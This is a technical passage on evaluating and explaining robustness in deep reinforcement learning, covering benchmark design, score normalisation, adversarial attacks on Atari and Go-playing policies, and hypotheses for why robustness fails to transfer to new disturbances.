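9. Report the average over seeds and the worst condition for each test, next to the nominal return.

Step 7 takes the most computation. Training three methods with five seeds each produces 15 policies, and attacking each policy with two algorithms at three settings each requires 90 adversaries. An engineer can reduce the computation by attacking only each method's median-performing run. Skipping the step is riskier, because a policy that withstands one type of adversary can fail badly against another, as Nakanishi and colleagues found on Walker2d.

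Step 6 requires a simulator with separate controls for each disturbance. *OmniPiano* (2026), a set of piano-playing tasks for simulated hands, has separate settings for the distribution, size and frequency of each disturbance, and a tester can combine them freely. Its observation noise affects the readings of the hands and the piano but not the fingering targets, so the music to be played stays the same.

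More seeds usually improve the estimate more than extra episodes do. If returns vary between training runs with standard deviation $\sigma_s$ and between episodes of one run with standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the standard error of the average over $n$ runs of $m$ episodes is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm}}$$

With $\sigma_s=400$ and $\sigma_e=600$, five runs of 20 episodes give a standard error of 189. Increasing this to 200 episodes per run reduces the standard error only to 180, while spreading the original 100 episodes over 20 runs reduces it to 108. The extra runs require more training time, which is why many papers stop at five.

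### Inside and outside the training range

Tests of step 8 are easier to interpret if they separate interpolation from extrapolation. Interpolation means that the test environments come from the range used in training, and extrapolation means that they lie outside it. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an early test around this distinction. They made three versions of six small control tasks: one with fixed parameters, one with random parameters around the fixed values, and one with extreme parameters beyond the random range. For Hopper, the values were:

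| Parameter | Fixed | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.40 to 0.60, or 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Body density | 1,000 | 750 to 1,250 | 500 to 750, or 1,250 to 1,500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5, or 1.1 to 1.4 |

They trained and tested on every pairing of the three versions and counted how often the policy reached a goal, such as walking 20 metres. Their interpolation score is the success rate after training and testing on random parameters. Their extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three success rates: fixed to random, fixed to extreme, and random to extreme. For example, rates of 80%, 50% and 20% give a score of 43%, below their ordinary average of 50%. If any of the three rates is zero, the score is zero.

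In the extreme version, every parameter lies outside the random range at once, so the test gives little evidence about a robot with, for example, unusual friction but ordinary weight. Packer and colleagues also chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on fixed parameters would perform poorly with the random ones and fail with the extreme ones. The size of the performance drop therefore depends partly on their choices.

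They compared two ordinary algorithms, PPO and the simpler A2C, with two schemes meant to improve generalisation. EPOpt runs the policy in many environments and learns only from the episodes with the lowest returns, here the worst tenth. RL² gives the policy a recurrent network that keeps its memory between episodes, so that it can identify its environment. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over the six tasks and five runs.

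| Method | Network | Fixed parameters | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Feed-forward | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | Feed-forward | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt with A2C | Feed-forward | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| EPOpt with PPO | Feed-forward | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| A2C | Recurrent | 81 | 72 | 61 |
| PPO | Recurrent | 27 | 41 | 22 |
| RL² with A2C | Recurrent | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| RL² with PPO | Recurrent | 22 | 30 | 21 |

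Packer and colleagues concluded that the ordinary algorithms generalised better than the specialised schemes. One reason is that the ordinary algorithms also trained on random parameters for the interpolation test, which is a form of domain randomisation. This variety in the training data produced much of the generalisation without any special learning rule.

The other reason is that the specialised schemes often failed to learn the task. EPOpt with A2C succeeded in only 2% of episodes even with fixed parameters, so its extrapolation score does not measure robustness. The training budget may explain this failure. EPOpt collected 100 episodes per round, so the 15,000 training episodes allowed 150 rounds, and only the last 50 rounds concentrated on the worst tenth of episodes. A2C normally relies on many small updates, whereas PPO goes over each batch several times.

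The conclusion is also too broad for the results in the table. With the same feed-forward network, EPOpt raised PPO's interpolation score by 15 percentage points and its extrapolation score by 11. The gains came from Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Hopper, which have continuous actions, while EPOpt made PPO worse on the other three tasks. RL² with PPO did badly, but so did ordinary PPO with a recurrent network, so the network was probably much of the problem.

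### What to hold fixed

EPOpt's results show that a robust method can look excellent or useless depending on its base learner. Network size also matters, as Zhao and colleagues found that PPO with 16 units per layer often withstood disturbances better than PPO with the usual 64. A fair comparison therefore uses the same base learner and network.

Both methods should also be trained for the same number of environment steps. If the robust method takes more computation per step, a second comparison at equal training time shows whether ordinary training would have made better use of the extra computation. The methods should get equal tuning too, since one tuned over 50 settings has an advantage over one left at its defaults. Packer and colleagues searched a grid of settings for every algorithm and chose those that performed best in the training version of the environment, so the extreme environments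 didn't influence the choice.

The test conditions also have to match. *MSK-Bench* (2026), which tests control of a simulated, muscle-driven human body, includes a comparison of two methods under the same success conditions, disturbance types and disturbance sizes within each task. It also measures success separately from whether the episode ended, so a policy doesn't pass merely by staying upright until time runs out.

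On Walker2d, Zhao and colleagues found that training return and performance under disturbance rose together at first, but the policy later began to overfit to its training environment. The checkpoint with the highest training return may therefore be less robust than an earlier one. Zhao and colleagues also compared seven variants of PPO on five tasks with four types of disturbance. In 18 of the 20 combinations of task and disturbance, variants with higher training returns tended to do worse under disturbance.

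The evidence for this second finding is weaker than it looks, because with only seven variants a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in absolute value to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only three of the 20 correlations do. But the results are reason enough not to choose a checkpoint by training return alone. The disturbances set aside for this purpose in step 1 are a better guide, provided they aren't reused in the final test.

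### Normalised scores and retained performance

Returns on different tasks have different scales, so researchers convert them before averaging. Chen and colleagues, whose library RobustRLlib provides the largest recent comparison, use

$$S=100\,\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

Here $R$ is the measured return, and $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are reference returns fixed across methods. For Hopper, $R_{\min}$ is −20.27, the return of a random policy, and $R_{\max}$ is 3,234.3, the return of an expert policy.

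A different measure is retained performance, the disturbed score divided by the nominal score of the same policy. The two can rank policies differently, as in this invented example with Hopper's reference returns:

| Policy | Nominal return | Disturbed return | Nominal score | Disturbed score | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3,000 | 1,800 | 92.8 | 55.9 | 60% |
| Careful | 2,000 | 1,600 | 62.1 | 49.8 | 80% |

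The careful policy retains more of its performance, but the fast policy earns a higher return in both conditions. If return includes everything that matters, the engineer should choose the fast one. A policy can retain a larger share of its performance because its return was low to begin with. Retained performance is still useful for identifying which disturbance harms a given policy most.

Computing the retained share from scores is safer than computing it from returns, which can be negative. On Pusher, where a robot arm pushes an object to a goal, the reference returns are −146.2 and −23.97. If a disturbance lowers the return from −30 to −60, dividing the returns gives a retained share of 200%, even though performance has fallen. The scores fall from 95.1 to 70.5, which gives a more sensible 74%.

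The same gain in normalised score can represent different improvements on different tasks, because the scores depend on each task's reference values. A gain of 300 in return adds 9.2 points on Hopper but 2.4 on HalfCheetah, where the expert's return is much higher, at about 12,000. For some tasks, Chen and colleagues use an ordinary algorithm's nominal return as the upper reference instead of an expert's.

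### Early common tests and Robust-Gymnasium

For years each group tested its own method on its own choice of disturbances. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) offered a common test of worst-case performance on six continuous-control tasks. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers over 60 tasks and includes disturbances to observations, rewards, actions and the environment.

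The experiments used only a few of these tasks. On HalfCheetah, the performance of PPO and SAC fell quickly as random noise on observations or actions grew, especially when the noise appeared only during testing. OMPO, a method designed to handle changing dynamics, did much worse on Ant when gravity and wind varied, and on Hopper when the lengths of the torso and foot varied.

Gu and colleagues compared ATLA with two other robust methods on two robot-arm tasks. In one task, the distance to a door and the height of its handle changed together. The most robust method was RSC, which rewrites parts of the recorded experience to break coincidental links between features of the scene. RSC was designed for this situation and ATLA for false sensor readings, so the result mainly shows that a method can do poorly outside its intended use.

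Gu and colleagues also used a large language model as the adversary for PPO on Ant. The model received the current state and reward and returned a false state. These false states did more damage than uniform random noise from the same range, and attacks every 100 steps did more damage than attacks every 500.

The main weakness is that the tests of robust methods also applied the disturbance during training, so they show how well the methods learn under a disturbance but not whether their robustness carries over to a new one. The test with noise absent from training covered only ordinary algorithms.

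### RobustRLlib's main comparison

Chen and colleagues (October 2026) tested 20 algorithms, six standard and 14 robust, on 220 disturbance configurations. They trained each algorithm with five seeds and ran 20 test episodes per seed and configuration. Half of the configurations are for online methods, which learn by running the simulator, and half are for offline methods, which learn from a fixed record of past experience. Each algorithm therefore ran on 110 configurations, for a total of 11,000 test episodes.

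On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the disturbances change gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10% at the mildest of four levels and by 40% at the strongest. Other tasks include a maze, a robot arm, a lunar lander and a racing car steered from camera images. Chen and colleagues applied these disturbances after training, but several of the robust methods had already used their own disturbances during training: false observations for ATLA, outside forces for RARL and varied physics for domain randomisation. The comparison mostly tests how policies cope with a different environment, since 212 of the 220 configurations alter the physics. The other eight alter the policy's actions, and none alters its observations.

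The robust group scored higher than the standard group at every level, but its lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest to 5.1 at the strongest as both groups' scores fell. This suggests that robust training helps less as the environment moves away from the training conditions. The lead might still have been stable as a percentage. For example, 5.1 points on a score of 30 is the same proportion as 10.2 on a score of 60.

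The lead is largest under the mildest disturbances, so some of it may not be due to robustness. Some policies may be better at the task because they have a stronger base learner or trained for longer, and these would lead even without a disturbance. The group averages can't separate these causes from robustness. The two groups also faced the online and offline halves of the test in different proportions, since the standard group has two online and four offline algorithms and the robust group has six online and eight offline.

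Chen and colleagues therefore also compared ten of the robust methods, each with its own base learner. The table shows the gains over the base learners in points, with 95% intervals, next to each family's lead over the average of all six standard algorithms.

| Family of methods | Gain over own base learner | Lead over all standard algorithms | Methods with a matching base learner |
|---|---|---|---|
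| Online, new learning rule | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 | 3 |
| Online, disturbed training environment | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 | 2 |
| Offline, new learning rule | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 | 1 |
| Offline, altered data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 | 1 |
| Offline, generated experience | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 | 3 |

For every family but one, the gain over its own base learner is smaller than its lead over the standard algorithms. The family that generates experience from a learned model of the environment had the largest lead over the standard algorithms, but it gained only 2.5 points over its base learner, and the interval for that gain includes zero. The intervals account for differences between training runs but not between tasks, so the gains on a new task could lie well outside them.

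Even the matched comparison isn't always fair. ATLA and ATLA-SA, its version with memory and the penalty on changed actions, were still trained for about five million steps, while PPO was trained for two million, so the gain of 5.5 points may partly reflect the extra training. Training PPO for five million steps would help settle this.

The gain of 6.6 points comes from RARL and from domain randomisation with SAC, which had the same step budgets as their base learners. However, domain randomisation had already varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10% during training on the three walking and hopping tasks. On those tasks, the mildest test level is at the edge of domain randomisation's training range, so only the stronger levels test whether it extrapolates.

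Most of the tasks have small observations. In the main comparison, no observation has more than 39 numbers except the racing car's camera images, and Hopper's has 11. Chen and colleagues tested a humanoid and other advanced robots separately.

### One disturbance at a time

The main comparison provides little evidence about different kinds of disturbance, so Chen and colleagues ran further tests on Hopper. The disturbances included random and adversarial sensor errors, altered motor commands, motor strength that drifts during an episode, pushes to the torso, and delays of up to 16 milliseconds.

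Among the online methods, domain randomisation with SAC did best when the dynamics changed and when actions arrived late. ATLA-SA, which is designed for disturbed observations, did best under those and also under disturbed actions. Among the offline methods, the best performer depended on the type of disturbance. Chen and colleagues conclude that the disturbance a method is designed for doesn't reliably predict where it will do well.

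In the online tests, however, the winners on dynamics and on observations were each built for that type of disturbance, so a method's stated purpose was a reasonable guide to these two winners. It didn't predict how well the same methods would do elsewhere. An engineer who expects disturbed actions shouldn't rule out ATLA-SA just because it was designed for faulty sensors.

The ranking may also depend on factors other than the defences. In the main comparison, algorithms that reuse old experience, such as SAC, generally scored higher on the walking and hopping tasks, which favours domain randomisation with SAC. ATLA-SA has memory and trained for longer than PPO. All these results come from Hopper, so the ranking could differ on another task.

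The adversarial tests are also fairly weak. They use fixed rules, such as a gradient search for the sensor error that changes the policy's action the most, rather than training a new adversary against each finished policy. They therefore don't show how the methods in this comparison would perform against a new adversary. On Hopper, ATLA-SA trained with errors of up to 0.075, while the attack's two limits were 0.02 and 0.05, both within the training limit if the scales are the same. The attack is also designed for networks without memory, so it is unclear how it applies to ATLA-SA.

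### Several disturbances together

A real machine can have a worn motor, a delayed signal and an unexpected load at the same time. Chen and colleagues tested such combinations on Hopper and Pusher, using ATLA-SA, the strongest online robust method in their results, and RORL, the strongest offline one. RORL learns from fixed data and penalises policies and values that change sharply between neighbouring states.

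On Hopper, friction, body mass and motor strength varied between episodes. The motors were also noisy, commands arrived 8 to 16 milliseconds late, and a force of 119 newtons occasionally pushed the torso. On Pusher, the physical properties of the arm and the object changed, the sensors were noisy, the time between decisions varied, and the goal moved by 25 centimetres.

Both methods fell below half of their nominal scores under the combined disturbances. Changed dynamics was the most harmful single disturbance on both tasks. On Hopper, delay was second and reduced the score by about two thirds, because a late correction can make the robot fall. On Pusher, moving the goal reduced the score by about a quarter. The combined disturbances reduced scores more than any single one did, so the combined score on Hopper must have been below about a third of the nominal score.

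These results show that robustness to one disturbance at a time doesn't guarantee robustness to several at once, but the test was severe. Chen and colleagues adapted the disturbances from two robotics projects that varied these properties during training, whereas ATLA-SA trained with fixed physics. On Pusher, the mass of the arm's links ranged from 0.03 to 32 times the normal value. The combined test didn't include domain randomisation, so it doesn't show how well a policy trained across such ranges would have done.

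## Why robustness often fails to carry over

ATLA-SA probably did poorly under combined disturbances because it had trained with fixed physics. Other failures are harder to explain. A policy may withstand the worst permitted sensor error but fail when the whole image gets slightly brighter, or it may beat the adversary it trained against but lose to a new one with the same powers. Researchers have proposed several causes, and an engineer needs to know which one applies, because a wider uncertainty set won't help a policy whose network is too small.

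### The uncertainty set does not match the real change

A limit on sensor error can exclude changes that a person would hardly notice. The usual limit for Atari games is one brightness level per pixel. If a white paddle on a black background moves sideways by one pixel, the pixels along its edges change by 255 levels. The new picture is then far outside the uncertainty set, where the robust part of the training does not constrain the policy.

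Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari policies with six changes of this sort: brightness and contrast, blur, small rotations, shifts of one or two pixels, a slightly different perspective, and the artefacts that image compression leaves. None of them requires any knowledge of the policy. The study measures the impact of a change as

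$$I=\frac{\text{Score}_{\text{clean}}-\text{Score}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{Score}_{\text{clean}}-\text{Score}_{\min}}$$

where $\text{Score}_{\min}$ is a fixed minimum for the game. An impact of 0 means that the policy lost nothing, and 1 means that it lost everything. In Pong, a policy that scores 21 undisturbed and −19.4 with compression artefacts has an impact of 40.4/42, or about 0.96.

The ordinary policies, which used double DQN (DDQN), a refinement of DQN, did badly. A rotation of 1.4 degrees reduced the BankHeist policy's score to 2, and blur reduced the Pong policy's to −21, the lowest possible. On JamesBond, changing the brightness and contrast had an impact of 0.91, compared with 0.45 for an attack that computes the smallest harmful perturbation. Policies can therefore be fragile to simple changes even without robust training.

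Korkmaz's more controversial claim is that robust training makes this fragility worse. The study compared ordinary policies with policies trained using RADIAL, which trains on computed bounds, and SA-DDQN, which adds a penalty for changed actions to DDQN. The best evidence comes from tests that varied the strength of a change. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel raised the impact to nearly 1 for an adversarially trained policy but hardly affected the ordinary one. If these values are on a 0 to 255 brightness scale, as the study's other settings suggest, the picture became brighter by only 1% to 8% of the full range.

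The results at fixed strengths are less clear. The table gives the impact of each change, so lower numbers are better.

| Change | BankHeist, SA-DDQN | BankHeist, RADIAL | BankHeist, ordinary | Pong, SA-DDQN | Pong, RADIAL | Pong, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
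| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Blur barely reduced the SA-DDQN policy's performance in BankHeist, but it removed almost all of the ordinary policy's. Across all 12 combinations of game and change, however, the impact was lower for SA-DDQN than for ordinary training in five, higher in four and the same in three.

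Most of these differences are tiny because Korkmaz reused the strengths from the tests of ordinary policies, where nearly every change on these two games already had an impact close to 1. When the ordinary policy has already lost nearly all its performance, a more fragile policy can't do visibly worse. The same choice makes the table weak evidence in favour of SA-DDQN, since the table includes only strengths at which ordinary policies fail. The evidence supports the narrower claim that robust training can make a policy much more fragile to one natural change and much less fragile to another.

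Korkmaz explains the results by spatial frequency, which measures how quickly brightness varies across a picture. A Fourier transform splits the picture into patterns that repeat at different rates, and the energy at frequency $f$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(f)=\sum_{\max(u,v)=f}|\mathcal{F}(u,v)|^2$$

where $\mathcal{F}(u,v)$ is the strength of the pattern that repeats $u$ times in one direction and $v$ times in the other. In a row of four pixels, adding 4 to each pixel changes only the pattern of frequency zero. Adding 4, −4, 4 and −4 changes only the pattern of the highest frequency. An L-infinity limit treats both changes as equally large, because neither alters any pixel by more than 4.

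In the spectra Korkmaz measured, the computed attack added high-frequency energy, compression artefacts removed it, and changes in brightness or perspective reduced low-frequency energy. According to Korkmaz, a policy trained only against high-frequency changes becomes more vulnerable to changes at other frequencies.

Two facts fit this explanation poorly. Blur and compression both remove fine detail, yet their impacts on SA-DDQN in BankHeist were 0.003 and 0.960 respectively. The usual uncertainty set also contains low-frequency changes, such as brightening the whole picture by one level, and RADIAL's bounds cover every change in the set. The size of the changes may be a simpler explanation for part of the pattern, since adding 3.1 to every pixel exceeds the limit on each one. But size doesn't explain why the ordinary policy performed better under the same change. A direct test would be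 to train one policy against low-frequency errors and another against high-frequency errors of equal size, then compare their weaknesses. Korkmaz measured only the spectra of the changes, so the frequency explanation remains a hypothesis.

Zhao and colleagues altered the training disturbances, so their experiments give better evidence on mismatch in general. On Walker2d, training with action noise helped against stronger action noise, but training with varied physics did not help in tests that varied the same physics. Mismatched training disturbances can therefore cause a failure, but matching them to the test doesn't always prevent one.

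### Different policies share weaknesses

Adversarial training might also leave in place weaknesses that ordinary policies have. Huang and colleagues had found in 2017 that perturbations computed against one Atari policy also harm other policies for the same game. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested whether they also work against adversarially trained policies and across games:

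1. Take one random frame from an episode of an ordinary DDQN policy and compute a small perturbation that changes the policy's action.
2. Scale the perturbation to a size at which random noise does little harm.
3. Add this one fixed pattern to every frame that an SA-DDQN policy sees, in the same game or a different one.

The table shows how much performance the SA-DDQN policies lost.

| Game | Random noise | Pattern from the same game | Pattern from another game |
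|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 2.3% | 39.7% | 54.6% |
| Pong | 1.9% | 100% | 65.9% |
| BankHeist | 6.1% | 75.8% | 24.1% |

RoadRunner and Pong were both tested with a pattern computed on a different game, CrazyClimber, which is about climbing buildings. This pattern did more harm on RoadRunner than one computed on RoadRunner itself.

A linear policy shows how a single pattern can push an agent towards the same action in many situations. Suppose the policy gives each action $a$ the score $w_a\cdot s$, where $s$ is the picture and $w_a$ is a list of weights, and takes the action with the highest score. Adding $\epsilon w_b$ to the picture raises the score of action $b$ by $\epsilon\|w_b\|^2$, whatever is on the screen. The other scores rise by less if their weights point in sufficiently different directions. Random noise of the same size has far less effect, because its contributions to each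 score mostly cancel.

Some of the tested policies behaved this way. When a pattern changed the ordinary CrazyClimber policy's action, the new action was the same one in 71% of cases, and the player became stuck. On JamesBond, the most common new action accounted for 35% of the changes and kept the player from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets the shared weak directions as evidence that such policies are approximately linear.

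Linearity alone doesn't explain why a pattern works in another game, because the weights learned for the two games must also be similar. Korkmaz suggests that the games share features that help a policy choose its actions but that small changes can easily alter. The form of the network seems to matter little, at least within one family. On Pong, patterns from one version of DDQN reduced the performance of four versions by at least 96%.

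Adversarial training may still help. With the more consistent of the study's two attacks, patterns from other games reduced the performance of ordinary policies by 82% on RoadRunner, 95% on Pong and 50% on BankHeist, all larger drops than SA-DDQN's. The comparison is rough because the patterns used against the two kinds of policy may have come from different games. The study also limited the total size of each perturbation rather than the change to each pixel, so a pattern concentrated on a few pixels could exceed the limit that SA-DDQN had trained for. SA-DDQN's failure would then be partly due to a mismatch between its training and the attack. Random noise is a weak control for such a pattern because it spreads the change over the whole image. Shuffling the pattern's pixels would be a better control.

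The experiment shows that these policies share weaknesses, because it altered the game images and measured the resulting loss in performance. It doesn't show why they share them. To test whether features common to the games are responsible, researchers would have to redraw the games without those features and train new policies.

### The policy learns to beat one adversary

A policy that trains against an adversary may learn a defence that works only against the attacks that adversary uses. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this most thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, using KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search then looks ahead. The amount of search is measured in visits, and KataGo plays better than any human from about 64 visits per move.

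In 2023, an overlapping group of researchers trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits. It generally plays badly and loses to amateurs, but it lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups and then captures the ring. People can learn to use this cyclic attack, and even novices can learn to defend against it.

Go should favour the defender. The adversary can make only legal moves, and a sound defence doesn't require the program to play worse against ordinary opponents. Tseng and colleagues examined three defences:

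- KataGo's developers had started a small share of its practice games from positions typical of the cyclic attack, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a per cent.
- The experimenters ran nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, with 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself, and the adversary then learned to beat the improved program.
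- They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate any two points directly.

They then froze each defended program and trained new adversaries against it. The adversaries could query the program's network but not access its weights. One result in the table, 27% at 65,536 visits, comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

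| Defended program | New adversary | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | The same cyclic adversary | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
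| After nine rounds | The same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, was new. The other attacks in the table are variants of the cyclic attack that differ in the size and position of the ring or in the stones inside it. To a person, these differences are slight and hardly affect how to defend. The new adversaries also needed much less training compute than the programs they beat. The gift adversary used 6% as much as its victim, the last adversary of the series 26%, and the separately trained one less than 5%.

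After nine rounds, the program still beat all eight earlier adversaries, so it hadn't cycled back to old weaknesses, as sometimes happens in alternating training. But the defences it had learned were too narrow to cover the next variant. Because the experimenters kept the program fixed and changed only the adversary, this is direct evidence that robustness to known opponents need not carry over to new ones.

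The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary's win rate against the program from the nine rounds dropped from 81% to 4% when the program searched eight times as many positions. A walking policy usually has no such search. The training opponents were also not very diverse, because all the adversaries in the series descended from one cyclic adversary. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and they suggest that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might give full protection. But finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Populations of adversaries are one way to get more variety.

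Another explanation, from KataGo's developer, is that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, which fails for large groups. But the vision transformer also lost to a retrained cyclic adversary, and it misjudged cyclic positions even on 11 by 11 boards, so convolution can't be the whole cause.

A later result looks more favourable to changing the network architecture. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) placed three transformer blocks among seven convolutional ones. The cyclic attack succeeded 23.91% of the time against this network, compared with 70.44% against a network of ten convolutional blocks. The test used 24 recorded games from the 2023 study, however, and a low success rate for old attacks is weak evidence of robustness to new ones. For example, the original cyclic adversary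 won only 2.5% of its games against the vision transformer at 512 visits, but after the adversary was retrained, it won 78% at 65,536 visits.

The argument is weaker for control tasks. A walking policy does not play a game against an opponent, and a limit on sensor error restricts an adversary far more than the rules of Go do. The Walker2d policy that withstood PPO adversaries but failed against SAC ones had been trained without any adversary, so it had only passed a weak test. To reduce the risk of weak testing, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 2,328 attackers for each method and task, compared with 30, 50 or 216 in the earlier work it cites.

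### Distorted values

Robust training can alter a policy's estimates of what its actions are worth. SA-DDQN adds the following penalty to the usual loss:

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\ -c\Big\}$$

Here $a^*$ is the preferred action in the true state $s$. The penalty reaches its minimum only when the estimated value of $a^*$ exceeds that of every other action by at least $c$ for all permitted observations. This makes the choice stable, but the true difference in value may be smaller than $c$.

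Suppose steering left is worth 10, steering right is worth 9.8, and $c$ is 1. If the penalty is strong enough to force a gap of 1, the network's values can get no closer to the true ones than 10.4 for left and 9.4 for right. If left then becomes worth 0.5 less, and the network's value for left also falls by 0.5, right is the better action, at 9.8 against 9.5. But the network's values are 9.9 for left and 9.4 for right, so the policy still steers left.

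The error can also spread, because each state's value enters the training targets of earlier states. If every state added an overestimate of 0.4, with $\gamma=0.99$ and an episode that never ended, the total overestimate would grow to 0.4/(1 − 0.99), or 40.

Ordinary Q-learning overestimates values too. Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attributes this partly to taking the maximum of noisy estimates. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the larger estimate averages 0.5. Tests for distorted values in a robust policy should therefore measure an ordinary policy as well.

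The survey cites studies in which Korkmaz argues that adversarially trained policies have inaccurate Q-functions. Korkmaz also wrote both Atari studies above, so they don't provide independent support. Other groups have shown that value errors affect robustness. Li and colleagues made DQN far more robust by training on its largest error, and Nakanishi and colleagues saw SAC collapse when its value estimates became too pessimistic. Both groups changed the training but tested mainly the kind of sensor errors used in it, so neither showed that correcting the values would improve carry-over.

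The explanation also has limits. A DQN policy only needs to rank its actions correctly, so a wider gap between their Q-values does no harm as long as the ranking stays correct. The wider gap also protects the policy from small sensor errors. PPO doesn't choose actions by comparing Q-values, so the example above doesn't apply to SA-PPO.

### Too little capacity

A small network may be unable to represent both the nominal behaviour and the responses to every disturbance. Networks for control tasks are small; for example, a Walker2d policy with two layers of 64 units has about 5,700 weights. If the policy uses some of them to cope with sensor errors, fewer may remain for unusual friction or a heavy load.

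A policy that lacks information can easily look as though it lacks capacity. Suppose the best correction for a leaning robot is twice the angle of lean on a dry floor and half the angle on ice. A policy that can't tell the floors apart has to compromise, and a larger network would not help. A larger network would not remove the trade-offs between states that Zhang and colleagues proved for false observations either.

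Little of the evidence supports the capacity explanation. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, smaller networks were often more robust, although this comparison did not involve adversarial training. After nine rounds, the Go program had enough capacity to beat eight adversaries without forgetting any of them. However, Tseng and colleagues say that a much deeper transformer might resist the cyclic attack. The comparison with 2,328 attackers cannot test this explanation, because all its policies are the same size, with two layers of 64 units.

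A poorly chosen adversary can produce the same symptoms as a small network. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent at a dangerous bridge. If there is a safe detour, the agent learns to take it when strong attacks occur near the bridge. If the bridge is the only way, strong attacks make the task impossible and the agent learns nothing. The paper's method therefore estimates how critical each state is and weakens the attack where the agent could not recover. With moderate settings, this preserved nominal performance and gave robustness over a wide range of disturbance sizes, and it did better than attacks of fixed or randomly chosen size. If the networks were equally large, at least part of the usual loss of performance comes from the strength of the attacks.

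An experimenter could directly test whether network capacity explains why robustness fails to carry over by training the same robust method with networks of several sizes and measuring how each policy performs on disturbances it had not seen. Without such a comparison, this explanation remains a plausible guess.

### Features specific to the training environment

Even without an adversary, a policy can fail because it relies on a feature that marked the goal only in training. Suppose that in a simulated warehouse the door a robot must open always has a red frame. The policy can learn to drive towards red, and the robot then drives past the door in a building with white frames. Worst-case training against small pixel errors does not correct this, because the frame stays red and the policy can still succeed without learning to recognise the handle. Such training may even strengthen the habit,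 since a large red area is easier to recognise through sensor errors than a small handle.

Ordinary exploration encourages this kind of dependence. Korkmaz notes in the survey that an agent can visit only part of a large environment, which biases the values it learns. The agent then mostly visits states that those values favour. The overfitting that Zhao and colleagues saw in long training runs may be related.

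The Go results may have a similar cause. Programs like KataGo learn mainly by playing against themselves, and an opponent of the same strength and habits seldom tries a strange strategy. The program can therefore learn a rule for judging groups of stones that works in its own games but fails when the stones form a ring. Tseng and colleagues infer by elimination that self-play is a likely cause, since the transformer had the same weakness. They did not train a program without self-play to test this.

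Ju and colleagues' results suggest that this weakness can arise without self-play. Their networks for the full-size board learned from a million games between strong human players, yet the convolutional one still had an attack rate of 70.44%. Rings of this kind may be too rare in both human games and self-play for networks to learn to handle them. But rarity can't be the only problem, because KataGo remained vulnerable after its developers added many such positions to its training.

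The best evidence from an intervention comes from Gu and colleagues' robot-arm test. The most robust method was RSC, which breaks coincidental links such as the one between a door's distance and the height of its handle, as one would expect if policies relied on such links. But the methods also differed in other ways, and the disturbance was present during training. A cleaner test would train the same base learner with and without the link, then break the link only in the test.

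### Finding the cause of a failure

An engineer can apply the same logic to a policy that fails a carry-over test. Each check in the table changes only one thing.

| Suspected cause | Existing evidence from interventions | Check on a failing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched uncertainty set | Mixed: adding the test disturbance to training sometimes helps | Add the failing change to training and see whether the return recovers |
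| Shared weakness | Transfer tests confirm the weakness, but not its origin | Apply errors computed on an ordinary policy, and shuffled copies of them as a control |
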